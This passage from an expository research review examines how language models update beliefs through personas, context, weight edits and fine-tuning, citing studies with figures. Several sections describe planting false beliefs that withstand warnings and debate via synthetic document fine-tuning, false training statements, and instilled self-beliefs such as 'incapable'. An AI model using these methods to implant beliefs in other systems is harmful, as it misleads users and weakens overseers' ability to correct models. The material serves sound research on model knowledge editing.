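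The team measured belief with a probe, on a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 is the average true one. They retrained the probe for every model whose weights had changed. They also had each model assert a false statement, told it that many experts disagreed, and recorded whether it stood by the claim. In another test, they checked whether the model reasoned from the claim when answering a related question. The results below are for Llama.

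| Training | Rise in probe reading | Stands by the claim | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light fine-tuning on a persona | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

(For emergent misalignment, the rise is for statements that deny historical atrocities or endorse the people responsible.)

Prompts and biographical examples also changed the probe reading very little. When challenged, models given only these kept asserting the persona's false beliefs even less often than lightly fine-tuned models did, although prompting had made Llama identify itself as the historical person every time. The fine-tuned models often withdrew a claim without leaving the role, so a model playing Darwin could stop defending the aether and still sound like Darwin. They kept asserting true statements from the same period 65% of the time,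 so they weren't withdrawing every claim that was challenged.

The roles did affect the model's activations. The probe's readings fell for all kinds of statements, but fell less for false statements the person would have believed than for ones the person would have rejected. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probe may partly track how plausible or likely a statement sounds. Individual readings also correlated only weakly (0.21) with which claims a model would defend.

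These results support the role-play explanation for personas that exist only in the context. They also show why it shouldn't be used to explain every strange answer, because deeper training produced models that defended the same kind of claim and reasoned from it. Challenging a model in a similar way after a long conversation would help to separate the cases that Geng and colleagues grouped together. If GPT-5 still refused a request after its debating partner had gone, and gave the partner's reasons when challenged, it would be natural to say that GPT-5 had changed its mind.

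### Context as evidence for a persona

A model has to work out from the text which role to play, and this can be a gradual inference. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* offers an equation for it. The experiments used lists of up to 128 questions of the form "Is the following statement something you would say?", with answers that suited a persona such as a narcissist or a moral nihilist. The equation predicts how likely the model is to answer the next question in the same way:

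log odds of the persona = b + γN^(1−α) + am

Here b is the log odds of the persona before any examples, N is the number of examples, and γ is the weight of the evidence they supply. If α were 0, every example would count equally. A value between 0 and 1 makes each new example count for less than the last. The final term covers steering, in which researchers add a persona's direction to the model's activations with strength m. The effect of each unit of strength is a. This account treats the examples as evidence and steering as a change to the prior.

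If b is −4, γ is 1, α is 0.5 and there is no steering, the log odds are −4 plus the square root of N.

| Examples in context | 0 | 4 | 16 | 36 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log odds | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Probability of the persona's answer | 2% | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% |

The persona's effect is small at first, rises sharply around the sixteenth example and then levels off. Steering that adds 1 to the log odds would move the halfway point from around the sixteenth example to the ninth. In general, the halfway point is at N = [−(am + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α)). A model's answers can therefore change suddenly even though the evidence builds up steadily.

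For Llama 3.1 8B, the equation's predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with data left out of the fitting, across five personas, and the predicted halfway points were nearly as accurate. But the equation has four adjustable numbers, the researchers fitted it to averages over many prompts, and all their main tests used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. It also covers only a choice between one persona and none, with every example favouring the persona.

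In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) had 12 models judge computer code, online comments and meals after a series of earlier verdicts that were mostly "yes" or mostly "no". The earlier verdicts shifted the probability of a "no" by about five percentage points on average, and five earlier verdicts had the same effect as fifty. If each verdict added evidence for giving the same answer to the next question, fifty should have had a larger effect.

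The two findings are compatible if the model infers what kind of judge it should be. Five rejections may show that the judge is strict, and a strict judge might reject only slightly more items than an ordinary one. The model would then learn nothing more from further rejections. In the persona experiments, by contrast, the persona almost completely determines the answer.

Roles can also change much faster than the equation suggests. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher et al., 2026) compared the activations of three open models in their normal assistant role with their activations in hundreds of other roles, and used the difference as a scale for how closely a model kept to the assistant role. Over conversations of up to 15 turns, models stayed close to that role when helping with code or writing, but drifted away when a simulated user was in emotional distress or asked about the nature of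 AI. The user's latest message predicted a model's position on the scale fairly well, but hardly predicted the change from its previous position. The paper concludes that a model's position depends more on the latest message than on where the model was before.

That fits the argument between two copies, where a new line of dialogue was enough to reverse the readings. To cover this case, the equation would need a hypothesis that two speakers are taking turns. Early turns would provide evidence for that hypothesis, and the next speaker's name or position would then determine which character answers.

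### Does a change of role break a norm?

A student who argues for a motion in one debate and against it in the next hasn't changed her mind. Likewise, if a model keeps its record of the facts while it plays a believer in chakras, it hasn't violated any norm of belief change. But a user who sincerely asks whether chakras exist wants the assistant's answer, so they may still have a complaint about honesty if the model replies in character.

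The case is different if the states that flip are the model's beliefs. Suppose a model's credence that it is conscious is 0.9 whenever it speaks for one side and 0.1 whenever it speaks for the other. While its credence is 0.9, it can predict that its next credence will be 0.1, though it expects to learn nothing in between. This violates the martingale property. Hedden, who rejects basic norms over time, could also criticize these credences, since the same evidence can't support both. The only way to avoid these objections is to count the two characters as separate believers, which some views of who the believer is allow.

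A model may also follow the rules correctly when inferring its role, yet seem to break them on the subject under discussion. For example, it might give a 2% chance that the next speaker believes in chakras, and expect a believer to say "yes" to a question about them 90% of the time and a sceptic 10% of the time. The probability of "yes" is then (0.02 × 0.9) + (0.98 × 0.1), or about 0.12. After 64 examples of a believer's replies, the chance of a believer might be 98%, which raises the probability of "yes" to about 0.88. The model has conditionalized correctly on evidence about the speaker without learning anything about chakras.

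The formula of Hofweber and colleagues, which reads those probabilities as credences, is better understood as measuring the character's belief here and the assistant's in an ordinary conversation. If we treat the two as the same belief, we will wrongly conclude that the model changed its belief greatly without evidence. A comparison over time therefore has to hold the role fixed, for example by clearly asking the model to stop playing a part and then repeating the question.

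The shifts after reading are harder to excuse as role-play. A person who reads a long political book may reasonably change her views, because the book may contain good arguments she hadn't considered. But she can usually tell from the cover which way it will argue, so she should allow for that in advance and not expect to end up closer to whichever author she picks. On average, the models that Geng and colleagues tested moved towards the politics of what they had read, so if their beliefs changed, the change was predictable from the choice of texts.

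## What happens to related beliefs when the weights are changed?

A change to the weights lasts, unlike a role that a model takes on in one conversation. When the developer trains the Norvane model to name Lind as chief executive, its answers about the ferries, the annual report and Reyes should change too, but the training procedure doesn't guarantee that they will.

### What a gradient step does

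Suppose the developer trains the model on the sentence "Lind runs Norvane", which we can call A. For every weight, the training algorithm works out how fast the log probability of A would rise if that weight increased slightly. The list of these rates is the gradient of A, or g(A). The algorithm then moves each weight a little in proportion to its rate, and a number called the learning rate, η, sets the size of the step:

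new weights = old weights + η × g(A)

No other sentence appears in this formula. The probability of a second sentence, B, changes only because the model uses some of the same weights to predict it. For a small step:

change in log p(B) ≈ η × g(A) · g(B)

The dot means we multiply the two gradients weight by weight and add the products. For example, an imaginary model might have only two weights, where g(A) is (2, 1) and η is 0.1.

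| Sentence B | g(B) | Change in log probability | What should happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Norvane's boss is Lind" | (2, 0) | +0.4 | Rise |
| "Norvane will sell its ferries" | (1, −2) | 0 | Rise |
| "Lind runs Oslo Airport" | (1, 1) | +0.3 | Not rise |

After this step the model is more likely to produce the paraphrase, but it is also more likely to say that Lind is in charge of an airport, and its belief about the ferries hasn't changed. The same relation holds in real models with billions of weights. *ChainEdit* (2025) reports that Qin and colleagues used the similarity between gradients to study how far a change to one fact carries over to related ones.

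Conditionalization has no such gaps because it updates every credence at once. When Ruth learned of Lind's appointment, for example, the rule also determined her new credence in a ferry sale. A gradient step would have the same result only if the overlaps between gradients happened to match the model's conditional credences.

They might match in part, depending on how the model arrives at its answers. Suppose it predicts a sale by retrieving who runs Norvane and then considering what that person would do. If it has the same conditional credences as Ruth, raising its credence in Lind to 0.99 would raise its credence in a sale to (0.8 × 0.99) + (0.3 × 0.01), or about 0.80, without any training on ferries. If the model instead stored its answer about the ferries separately, its credence in a sale could stay at 0.55.

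Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, give a reason to expect the worse outcome. Developers pre-train a model on a fixed body of text and then tune it on a fixed set of human ratings, so neither stage requires the model to take in new information well as the world changes. They therefore see little reason to expect a few more steps of the same kind to amount to rational revision. The training text does contain many examples of people changing their minds, which may well help a model revise its beliefs within a conversation, but it is less clear how they would improve the way the algorithm changes the weights.

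### An edit in an artificial world

Model editing means changing a model's weights to replace a particular answer, such as the name of a chief executive. It is often hard to say which other answers should change as a result. For example, if a model learns that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots, they could both be American or both be Canadian. Hase and colleagues therefore built an artificial world in which they could calculate how confident a model should be in each related claim.

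The world consists of short sentences about people and things from the database Wikidata, such as "Arthur Green educated at GT school of architecture". Some facts make others more likely. For instance, where people studied affects their occupation, and where they were born affects their citizenship. The researchers generated 204 million tokens of such sentences, deliberately including some noise, and trained a small language model with 83 million parameters on them from scratch. The model memorized over 90% of the 100,000 true facts.

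They then fitted a Bayesian model to the same text by counting sentences. Its credence that a person attended a school depends on how often the text said so, and its credence about the person's occupation is an average over the possible schools:

P(occupation) = Σ P(occupation | school) × P(school)

This has the same form as Jeffrey's rule, so an edit that changes the credences about a person's school also changes the credence about their occupation. The team treated each edit as either 1,000 new sentences or just enough new sentences to bring the credence in the new fact to 0.95.

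They edited the language model by keeping its original weights fixed and training a rank-1 LoRA adapter, a very small addition to some of those weights. One edit changed Grace Stone Coates's place of education to San Salvador University. In this artificial world, that should change her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician. The model accepted the new university but did not infer the new occupation. It didn't even accept a sentence saying that the new fact was true.

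The table covers all the edits that should have changed a related answer. The errors are average distances from the Bayesian credence.

| | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Edited fact: accuracy | 90% | 100% |
| Edited fact: error | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Related fact: accuracy | 97% | 1% |
| Related fact: error | 0.34 | 0.59 |
| Same kind of fact about someone else: accuracy | 91% | 90% |

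The fall from 97% to 1% probably occurred because the model failed to update its answers about each person's occupation, not because the edit destroyed knowledge. The correct answers changed with the edit, so a model that kept its old ones would also have dropped to almost zero. We would expect this failure if the model had stored schools and occupations separately.

The model was also unlikely to revise its beliefs coherently. Before the edit, its average error on related facts was already 0.34, its probabilities for logically connected sentences broke the laws of probability, and it didn't seem to have learned what "and", "or" and "not" mean. Hase and colleagues used only one editing method and acknowledge that a larger model might do better.

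Tests on ordinary language models gave similar but less stark results. Cohen and colleagues assembled RippleEdits, a set of 5,000 edits with questions about the facts that each edit should affect. According to the survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), models whose weights had been edited got fewer than half of these related facts right, and larger models did better than smaller ones. *ChainEdit* reports that the hardest questions test logical generalization, in which a model must combine the new fact with others it already has.

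### Training a model on what follows from the evidence

Betz and Richardson found a way to make new evidence spread to related beliefs, using 60 small networks and an even simpler world of 200 objects in a fixed order. Every sentence places one object before or after another. Fifteen simulated authors, who agreed about part of the order and disagreed about the rest, wrote the training texts. The researchers measured a network's credence by hiding the word for "before" or "after" and checking the probability the network gave each word.

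The networks that learned from all the authors were inconsistent, even though each author was consistent. In some networks, over 15% of the tested cases broke the rule that if a comes before b and b comes before c, then a comes before c.

The researchers then had each network train on its own writing. At every step they prompted it with sentences it strongly believed, let it continue, kept the texts it considered most probable, and trained it on them together with some of the original text. After this, violations of the rule became less frequent. Next they introduced a sentence that contradicted something all the authors had agreed on, in one of four ways:

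- They put the new sentence into a fifth of the prompts from which the network wrote its texts.
- They added it to the texts after the network had written them.
- They added it to a fixed record of what the network had believed before.
- They trained the network on the new sentence alone.

With the first two methods, the networks came to believe the new sentence fully, and their other beliefs stayed about as coherent as before. Training on the sentence alone also made the networks believe it, but left their other beliefs badly inconsistent. Adding the sentence to a record of old beliefs was no better. Violations of the ordering rule more than quadrupled, and the networks ended up with no informative beliefs about the order.

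The formula for a gradient step suggests why. Training on the new sentence alone raises the probability of that sentence and changes other probabilities only where their gradients happen to overlap with its own. When a network writes a text that starts from the new sentence, it can work out some of the consequences as it writes, and training on the text then trains each of those consequences directly. Training on the old record instead reinforces beliefs that the evidence has just undermined.

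The resulting change only roughly followed conditionalization. Once Ruth is certain of Lind's appointment, her credence in a sale and her credence in a sale given the appointment have to be equal. Conditionalization requires her to raise the first from 0.55 to 0.8, but she could also make them equal by raising the first to 0.7 and lowering the second to 0.7. Betz and Richardson's networks adjusted both credences, which never became fully equal. The researchers call the networks "noisy Bayesian agents" at most. Separate runs with the same network sometimes produced very different results, for reasons the researchers could not identify. The language they used can only describe how objects are ordered, so it is much simpler than English.

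### Writing out the consequences in advance

Developers can also include a claim's consequences in the training data. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) studied this method, called synthetic document fine-tuning, with 24 false claims. For each claim, the researchers started with a detailed description of a world where the claim was true. A language model then wrote news articles, textbooks, academic papers and other documents set in that world. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web texts, and compared the results with those of AlphaEdit, which makes targeted edits to the weights.

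One of the false claims was that cakes usually bake at 450°F, when they actually bake at 350°F. To see how far the belief had spread, the researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, answer questions about safety rules in commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast hot ovens wear out. Another model classified each answer as fitting the false claim or the truth, and skipped the unclear ones.

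Models trained on documents used the false claims in all three kinds of task, though less reliably when the claim was absurd. AlphaEdit did poorly throughout, often implanting one part or consequence of a claim without the rest, much as happened in Hase and colleagues' artificial world.

The new beliefs were also hard to reverse. When the researchers told the models that their fine-tuning had included something false and that they should answer from common sense, belief fell only slightly. Most of the beliefs survived a four-turn debate with a model that pointed out contradictions. Longer reasoning made no consistent difference in Qwen3 32B, which sometimes cited the usual advice to bake at 350°F but still chose 450°F.

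Training on the most absurd claims left the models with inconsistent beliefs. A model trained on documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law instead of an inverse square law used the false law to solve physics problems and even adjusted its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But when the researchers asked it to find the errors in a text that stated this law, it correctly called the law false.

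Probes gave similar results. An ordinary truth probe classified most implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. Slocum and colleagues then ran a harder test on Llama 3.1 8B, training probes to find any direction that separated implanted falsehoods from true statements. These probes detected most of the false claims, but missed all those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five believable falsehoods about earlier events. Slocum and colleagues caution that a detectable difference does not necessarily mean the model disbelieves a claim, since the synthetic documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise.

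It is hard to say how much of the spread came from the model's own inferences. The descriptions used to generate the documents included some implications of each claim, so the training text may have stated some of what was later tested. It probably included little about the maintenance budgets of bakeries, though, so the model may have inferred that part itself. The team also found that varied documents spread a belief much better than paraphrases of the same description. This fits the account of gradient steps, because paraphrases repeat the same few statements, while a new document may train the model on statements that appear nowhere else in the set.

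### Does training take the source into account?

A thinker who conditionalizes will discount a report from a source she considers unreliable. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) tested what happens when part of a model's new training text is false. They continued the pre-training of four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on statements about 52 established facts. In a chosen share of the statements, they replaced the truth with a plausible falsehood, such as that the capital of France is Marseille.

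| Share of false statements | Answers that matched the falsehood |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | over 55%, up to about 64% |

(Their summary gives "over 55%" for every share from 50% upwards, but in their detailed results the models reach that level only at 90%.)

Throughout, between a quarter and a third of the answers matched neither the truth nor the falsehood. Among the rest, the share of false answers was close to the share of false statements in the text. About one in ten were false when 10% of the statements were false, and a little under half when 50% were. The models seem to have learned how often each claim appeared in the new text and to have made little use of their earlier knowledge. Someone who was nearly certain that Paris is the capital of France, and then read a text in which half the statements gave Marseille, would instead conclude that the text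 was unreliable.

The models trained for 12,000 steps on only these 52 items, which is unusually heavy exposure. Individual answers also tended to change abruptly after long periods with no visible effect. When the text was entirely false, a shift became visible after about 1,000 steps.

Some related beliefs changed too. Early on, a model that had learned the wrong atomic number for helium, 4, explained it by stating that helium has 4 protons, which is what the wrong number implies. Later the model still gave the wrong number, but its explanations broke down into repetition. Scores on a test of common sense also fell sharply, far more than after similar training on true statements, which looks more like general damage than inference. When asked in Russian, the models also gave fewer correct answers than before, but they gave unclear answers more often than the falsehood they had learned.

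Other experiments show that what a model learns from a text in training can depend on the text's source. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) gave famous people random aliases, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra. They fine-tuned Pythia, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, on definitions of the aliases and on questions and answers about them. Every definition began with one of two meaningless tags. Definitions with the first tag always agreed with the answers, and definitions with the second never did.

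In a second stage, the model trained only on definitions of new aliases, with no questions to show which definitions were correct. It then answered questions about the new aliases better when their definitions had carried the reliable tag. The model had learned to predict both kinds of definition equally well, but those with the reliable tag had more effect on its answers to other questions.

*Taken out of context* (2023) reports a similar result with two invented news sources that described the same chatbots differently. The fine-tuning text included examples of how some of the chatbots behaved, which matched one source's descriptions more often than the other's. For chatbots without examples, the fine-tuned models gave the more reliable source's answer.

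Hase and colleagues mention Krasheninnikov and colleagues' result as a sign that models may have some learned ability to revise beliefs rationally. But the effect was small and appeared only in models with at least about a billion parameters. On the main test, it also appeared only when the alias came before the person's name in the definition. When the researchers asked directly whom an alias stood for, definitions with a completely new tag led to better answers than those with the reliable tag, and the researchers could not explain why.

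They suspect the cause is how gradients align. In terms of the earlier formula, the first stage of training would have increased the overlap between reliable-looking definitions and the answers that depend on them. If so, training can change the overlaps, and a developer might be able to train a model so that later updates spread further.

Churina and colleagues' models had less opportunity to learn whom to trust, because true and false statements came in the same styles, with no tag or named source to distinguish them.

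### From a reaction to a belief about oneself

In these experiments, the training text stated the new belief outright, but in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) used training text that didn't state it. They took their predictions from Aaron Beck's theory of psychotherapy, in which a core belief about oneself, such as "I am incapable", shapes how a person reacts to events, explains them and copes with them.

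GPT-4o wrote roughly 340 brief reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, for each of six core beliefs (that one is worthless, unlovable or incapable, and the three opposites). The reactions rarely named the belief. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned ten open models, with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, on one set of reactions at a time. They then gave the models a questionnaire written by clinicians, in which each situation has six possible replies, one for each belief. The main results cover 60 items with types of question that were not in the training, such as why an event happened or what the person would remember.

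Before training, the models chose each belief's reply 16.7% of the time on average, as they would by chance. After training, the share for the trained belief rose by 14 to 24 percentage points, depending on the model. A general shift towards gloomy or cheerful replies doesn't fully explain this rise. When a model chose a reply with the right tone, it picked the trained belief 46% to 52% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if only tone mattered. The exception was training on "unlovable", which raised the share for "worthless" more than the share for "unlovable".

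The beliefs also affected unrelated tasks. Wu and colleagues asked models factual questions and let them answer "I don't know". On questions that both versions could answer correctly, models trained on "incapable" gave that answer 2.7 to 5.6 times as often as those trained on "capable".

A few hundred short replies had remarkably broad effects, in areas the training text hardly touched. But the change was not a response to evidence. A gloomy remark about a late bus is not evidence about whether a language model can answer a factual question, and the model's own correct answers would be evidence against the belief that it is incapable.

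Wu and colleagues also presented the same sentences as the thoughts of someone called Sam, or as examples on a therapy worksheet. A sensible reader of a worksheet wouldn't conclude anything about her own abilities, but the worksheet still produced a shift of 11 points in Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 22 points when the sentences were the model's own replies.

The models may have inferred what kind of speaker would produce such replies and then answered as that speaker, much as they do with a persona in a long conversation. The shift kept 44% to 88% of its size under other instructions, including a standard assistant prompt, so it was not confined to the training role. The models had also become more likely to give a certain type of reply largely regardless of the situation. When the researchers subtracted how probable each reply was after a neutral opening, the shift in Llama 3.1 8B fell to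 6 points and no longer favoured the trained belief over others with the same tone. Wu and colleagues did not test whether contrary evidence would change the instilled beliefs.

### When a change spreads too far

An update can also change beliefs it wasn't meant to change. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, found this in models trained on synthetic documents, which often mention invented companies, people or products. The models came to believe that these inventions existed, as intended, but they also became more willing to believe in other things that don't exist. Nutter and colleagues call this reality drift.

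They compared two ways of applying the documents. Developers usually train a finished chatbot on them. In the alternative, which the paper calls grafting, the developer goes back to the base model, a copy of the weights saved after pre-training and before any chatbot training. The documents change the base model's weights, and the developer adds the same change to the finished chatbot:

grafted weights = chatbot's weights + change learned on the base model

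The table shows the results for Qwen3 14B. Its training documents described a model with one of four peculiar habits, such as promoting itself. The first three rows give the model's credence that something is real, and the last row gives the difference in credence between real things and made-up ones that the documents never mentioned.

| | Original chatbot | Trained directly | Grafted |
|---|---|---|---|
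| Inventions in the documents | 25% | 95% | 98% |
| Harry Potter | 1% | 55% | 25% |
| Tyrell Corporation (from *Blade Runner*) | 3% | 53% | 18% |
| Real minus made-up | 87 points | 31 points | 70 points |

A little of this drift might be reasonable. A model that learns that an unfamiliar company is real could sensibly become less sure that other unfamiliar names are made up. But the documents contain no evidence that Harry Potter exists, so a sensible reader would not raise the probability that he does from 1% to 55%.

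The same pattern appeared, more mildly, with five false claims about the world. Direct training reduced the gap between real and made-up things from 87 points to 67, while grafting reduced it only to 81. Grafting implanted the claims less strongly (82%, against 93% for direct training), so Nutter and colleagues also stopped the direct training early, when the false beliefs were about as strong as in the grafted model. The gap was then 60 points, so weaker beliefs can't explain grafting's advantage.

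Direct training on the false claims also made the models' preferences less consistent. The score for how decisively a model prefers one option to another fell from 65 to 31 with direct training and to 60 with grafting.

The researchers think that direct training interferes with what the model learned during chatbot training. Their tests on OLMo 3 32B, whose developers have published weights from many stages of training, support this. Of the changes learned at different stages, only the one learned before chatbot training left both the model's preferences and its sense of what is real largely intact.

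Documents normally come before chatbot training, so the researchers also trained a version of Qwen3 14B in that order. It believed in the made-up things the documents described, but its credence in other made-up things was only 5 points higher than that of a similar model trained without the documents. Grafting only partly reproduces this result. In the grafting experiment, the average credence in made-up things was 50% after grafting and 61% after direct training.

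An update that looks more like a response to evidence evidently doesn't always leave a model more coherent. Conditionalization starts from a thinker's current beliefs, and direct training at least adjusts the weights in response to the chatbot's own predictions. Grafting doesn't use those predictions. It adds a change calculated for an earlier model, yet it leaves the chatbot's other beliefs more coherent than direct training does. The change may transfer so well because the base model and the chatbot presumably share most of their factual beliefs.

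### Spread and rational revision

Targeted edits mostly leave related beliefs unchanged. Training on varied documents changes many of them, and so does training on text in which a model works out the consequences for itself, probably because the model then gets some training on each consequence. The first-person reactions show that such training isn't always necessary, since a model's belief about itself can spread to areas that the training text barely covered.

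Related beliefs must also change by the right amount for the spread to count as rational revision. In these experiments, only Hase and colleagues and Betz and Richardson compared credences with a Bayesian standard. Hase and colleagues found that related answers barely adjusted, while Betz and Richardson found that they adjusted roughly as the standard requires. Slocum and colleagues' judge recorded only which of two claims an answer fitted. The Norvane model would pass such a test if training on Lind's appointment raised its credence in a ferry sale from 0.55 to 0.95, although the right credence is 0.8.

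A belief can also have the right strength now but respond badly to later evidence. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) distinguishes a belief's content (the prediction it gives now) from its weight (how many new observations that prediction is worth). Someone who has seen 64 results and someone who has seen only an accurate summary of them should react in the same way to 16 more. But when researchers told models a rate, its weight depended on how they asked about it. The rate was worth 54 observations under one question, and no evidence changed the belief under another, though the Bayesian answer to both was the same. These beliefs came from prompts and similar methods, but the test would work equally well on beliefs from training.

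Slocum and colleagues found that the models' beliefs resisted challenge, which they treat as a mark of genuine belief. For a reader who trusted the documents, 40,000 of them in agreement would be strong evidence, so a few opposing arguments perhaps shouldn't change her mind. But a warning that the documents were false undermines all of them at once. It should greatly reduce her confidence unless she has some reason to distrust it, yet it hardly reduced the models' confidence.

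With synthetic documents, people and other models work out many of the consequences before the update begins, so they deserve much of the credit for how rational the result is. Betz and Richardson's networks can more fairly be said to have revised their own beliefs, because they wrote the texts that drew further conclusions from the evidence. The developer of the Norvane model could use either method, but the new text should cover the ferries and the annual report as well as the appointment. Someone should also check afterwards that the model hasn't come to believe that Lind runs an airport.

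## Does reading a fact in a prompt have the same effect as training on it?

The Norvane model can learn of Lind's appointment from an announcement pasted into its prompt or from further training. If both texts contain the same information, a coherent learner should draw the same conclusions from either, unless it has reason to trust one more. In practice, models usually draw more conclusions from a fact in their prompt than from one they were trained on. For example, after fine-tuning on sentences that all begin "Tomas Lind runs", a model may be unable to say who runs Norvane.

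### What each route makes available

When the announcement is in the context, all later computations can look up its keys and values, so the model can use the text to answer questions its writer didn't anticipate. Training doesn't save these keys and values, and any information that didn't help the model predict the next word may be lost.

Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, compare this with old experiments on rats. Rats that explored a maze when they were neither hungry nor thirsty ignored the food and water there. When they were hungry later, they ran straight to the food, so they had learned where it was before they needed it. They argue that neural networks mostly fail to store such information in their weights. A model trained on "Plato taught Aristotle" learns to say whom Plato taught, but not necessarily who taught Aristotle. Networks did better on many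 tests of this kind when a perfect search system put the relevant training text back into their context.

### The reversal curse

The best-known case is the reversal curse, which Berglund, Tong and colleagues found in GPT-3 and Llama 1 (*The Reversal Curse*, 2023). They fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", with 30 paraphrases of each that kept the name first. The model then produced the right description from a name half the time, but it never produced the right name from a description, and it gave the right name no higher probability than a random one. But GPT-4 could easily reverse such a sentence when it was in the context.

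The training never required the model to predict a name from a description. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) confirmed that this matters. Models they trained to fill in hidden parts of sentences could answer many reversed questions, but accuracy on those questions fell to zero when the researchers never hid the name that came first in a sentence.

In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) added sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to the training text, and a one-billion-parameter model's accuracy on reversals rose from near zero to about 50%. Someone who conditionalized on such a sentence would learn nothing about whom Alice married. These sentences help the model only because they change how training stores the other facts.

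Even a model that answers in both directions may not base both answers on a single belief. Coda-Forno and colleagues trained a classifier on the differences between a model's activations for pairs of facts. In Gemma 3 4B, the classifier couldn't distinguish a fact and its reverse from two unrelated facts. The model seems to have stored the two directions separately, though the classifier could detect only linear patterns. If it did, a later correction might change only one direction. The Norvane model could then name Lind when asked who runs the company but, when asked what Reyes does, still say she is the chief executive.

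### The same text by both routes

*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compared fine-tuning Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of made-up facts with putting the same set in its context. For the largest sets, whose documents repeated one another, the context included only an eighth of the documents. Most of the facts used nonsense words, so the model couldn't rely on what it already knew.

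| Information in the text | Conclusion tested |
|---|---|
| Femp are more dangerous than glon | Glon are less dangerous than femp |
| All glon are yomp; all troff are glon | All troff are yomp |
| Gruds are a type of abmes | Abmes include gruds |
| Gruds are abmes; abmes are rony | Gruds are rony |

The last two rows come from a network of 110 made-up categories that copies the structure of real ones. Gruds correspond to dogs, abmes to mammals and "rony" to warm-blooded.

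Overall, the model drew more correct conclusions from text in its context than from text it was fine-tuned on. On Berglund and colleagues' celebrities, it was nearly perfect with the text in context and almost always wrong after fine-tuning, which is worse than guessing among the four names on offer. The fine-tuned model always chose names it had learned to give as answers during training. The advantage of context was also large for the syllogisms in the second row, but smaller for the nonsense comparisons in the first.

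Within the network of categories, fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals, perhaps because other facts pointed to the same answer. A model fine-tuned on "birds include eagles" can't directly reverse it, but "eagles have wings" also suggests that an eagle is a bird. When the text gave only one fact about a category, the model had difficulty inferring what followed from it, whether it was fine-tuned on the text or read it in a prompt.

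The researchers then had a model write out rephrasings, reversals and other consequences of the training text while that text was in its context, and added the results to the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning now worked about as well as reading the text in context, and better in many tests. The original text had already contained all the information, so the fine-tuned model had lacked only the inferences. Betz and Richardson's small networks benefited similarly from training on text they had written themselves.

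### Making a model study the news

Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025), in *New News*, compared prompting with fine-tuning using 75 invented news items and 375 questions about what followed from them. One item defines the "addiplication" of x and y as (x + y) · y, and a question asks for the addiplication of 3 and 4, which is 28. Qwen2.5 models with at least 3 billion parameters answered well when the news was in the prompt, but poorly after fine-tuning on the news alone.

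The team had the models prepare their own training material in three ways. The models paraphrased the news, listed its implications, or made up questions and then answered them with the news in context. Training on paraphrases helped little. Training on questions and answers worked best. On mathematics and coding, the larger models did almost as well after this training as they did with the news in context, but on discoveries, records and political events, having the news in context still worked clearly better.

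The format of the training text also mattered. When each training example gave the news first and then a question and answer, the models learned almost nothing. Park and colleagues call this contextual shadowing. With the news already in the context, the model predicts the right answer, so training barely changes the weights to store the news. This could be a problem when training on textbooks, which usually define a term before using it.

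Context distillation is a more direct way to make training on a document have the same effect as reading it in a prompt, because that effect is the training target. *RoDeL* (2026) describes a "teacher" model that answers questions with a document in its context and a "student" that is trained to give the same answers without the document. Both often start as the same model. This training doesn't control what happens when the student sees the document again.

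Once a Bayesian such as Ruth has conditionalized on Lind's appointment, hearing the same news again should leave all her credences unchanged. *When Context Returns* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested distilled models in 14 set-ups. In 8 of them, restoring the original context lowered accuracy and often turned right answers into wrong ones. Penalizing the models during training for answering differently with and without the context reduced this harm in 12 of the 14 set-ups. The contexts were instructions and hints for medical questions, games and mathematics, so the result may not hold for plain facts.

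### Facts that a model has stored but can't reach

A model can learn a fact in training and still give a wrong answer when asked about it. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) trained two copies of the small model Pythia-410M on identical sentences about the capitals of invented countries. The first copy had seen only plain statements, while the second had earlier practised with other countries in five formats. Both could complete "The capital of X is". When the prompt was "- Capital of X:", which didn't exactly match any of the five formats, the first copy was right 0% of the time and the second 97.7%.

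The first copy had still stored the capitals. When the researchers replaced its activations just before the answer with those from the familiar wording, its accuracy rose from 0% to 96%. Earlier practice helped even when it taught the wrong capitals, so the second copy had learned a general way of retrieving facts. A researcher who tested only the unfamiliar wording would have wrongly concluded that the first copy had no beliefs about the capitals.

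A model that reasons before answering can sometimes do this retrieval itself. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on new facts, then rewarded it for reasoning its way to correct answers. On syllogisms, it then did about as well as a model with all the facts in its context. The skill also carried over to a second set of facts not used in the reward training, whereas adding written-out inferences to the first set didn't help at all with the second.

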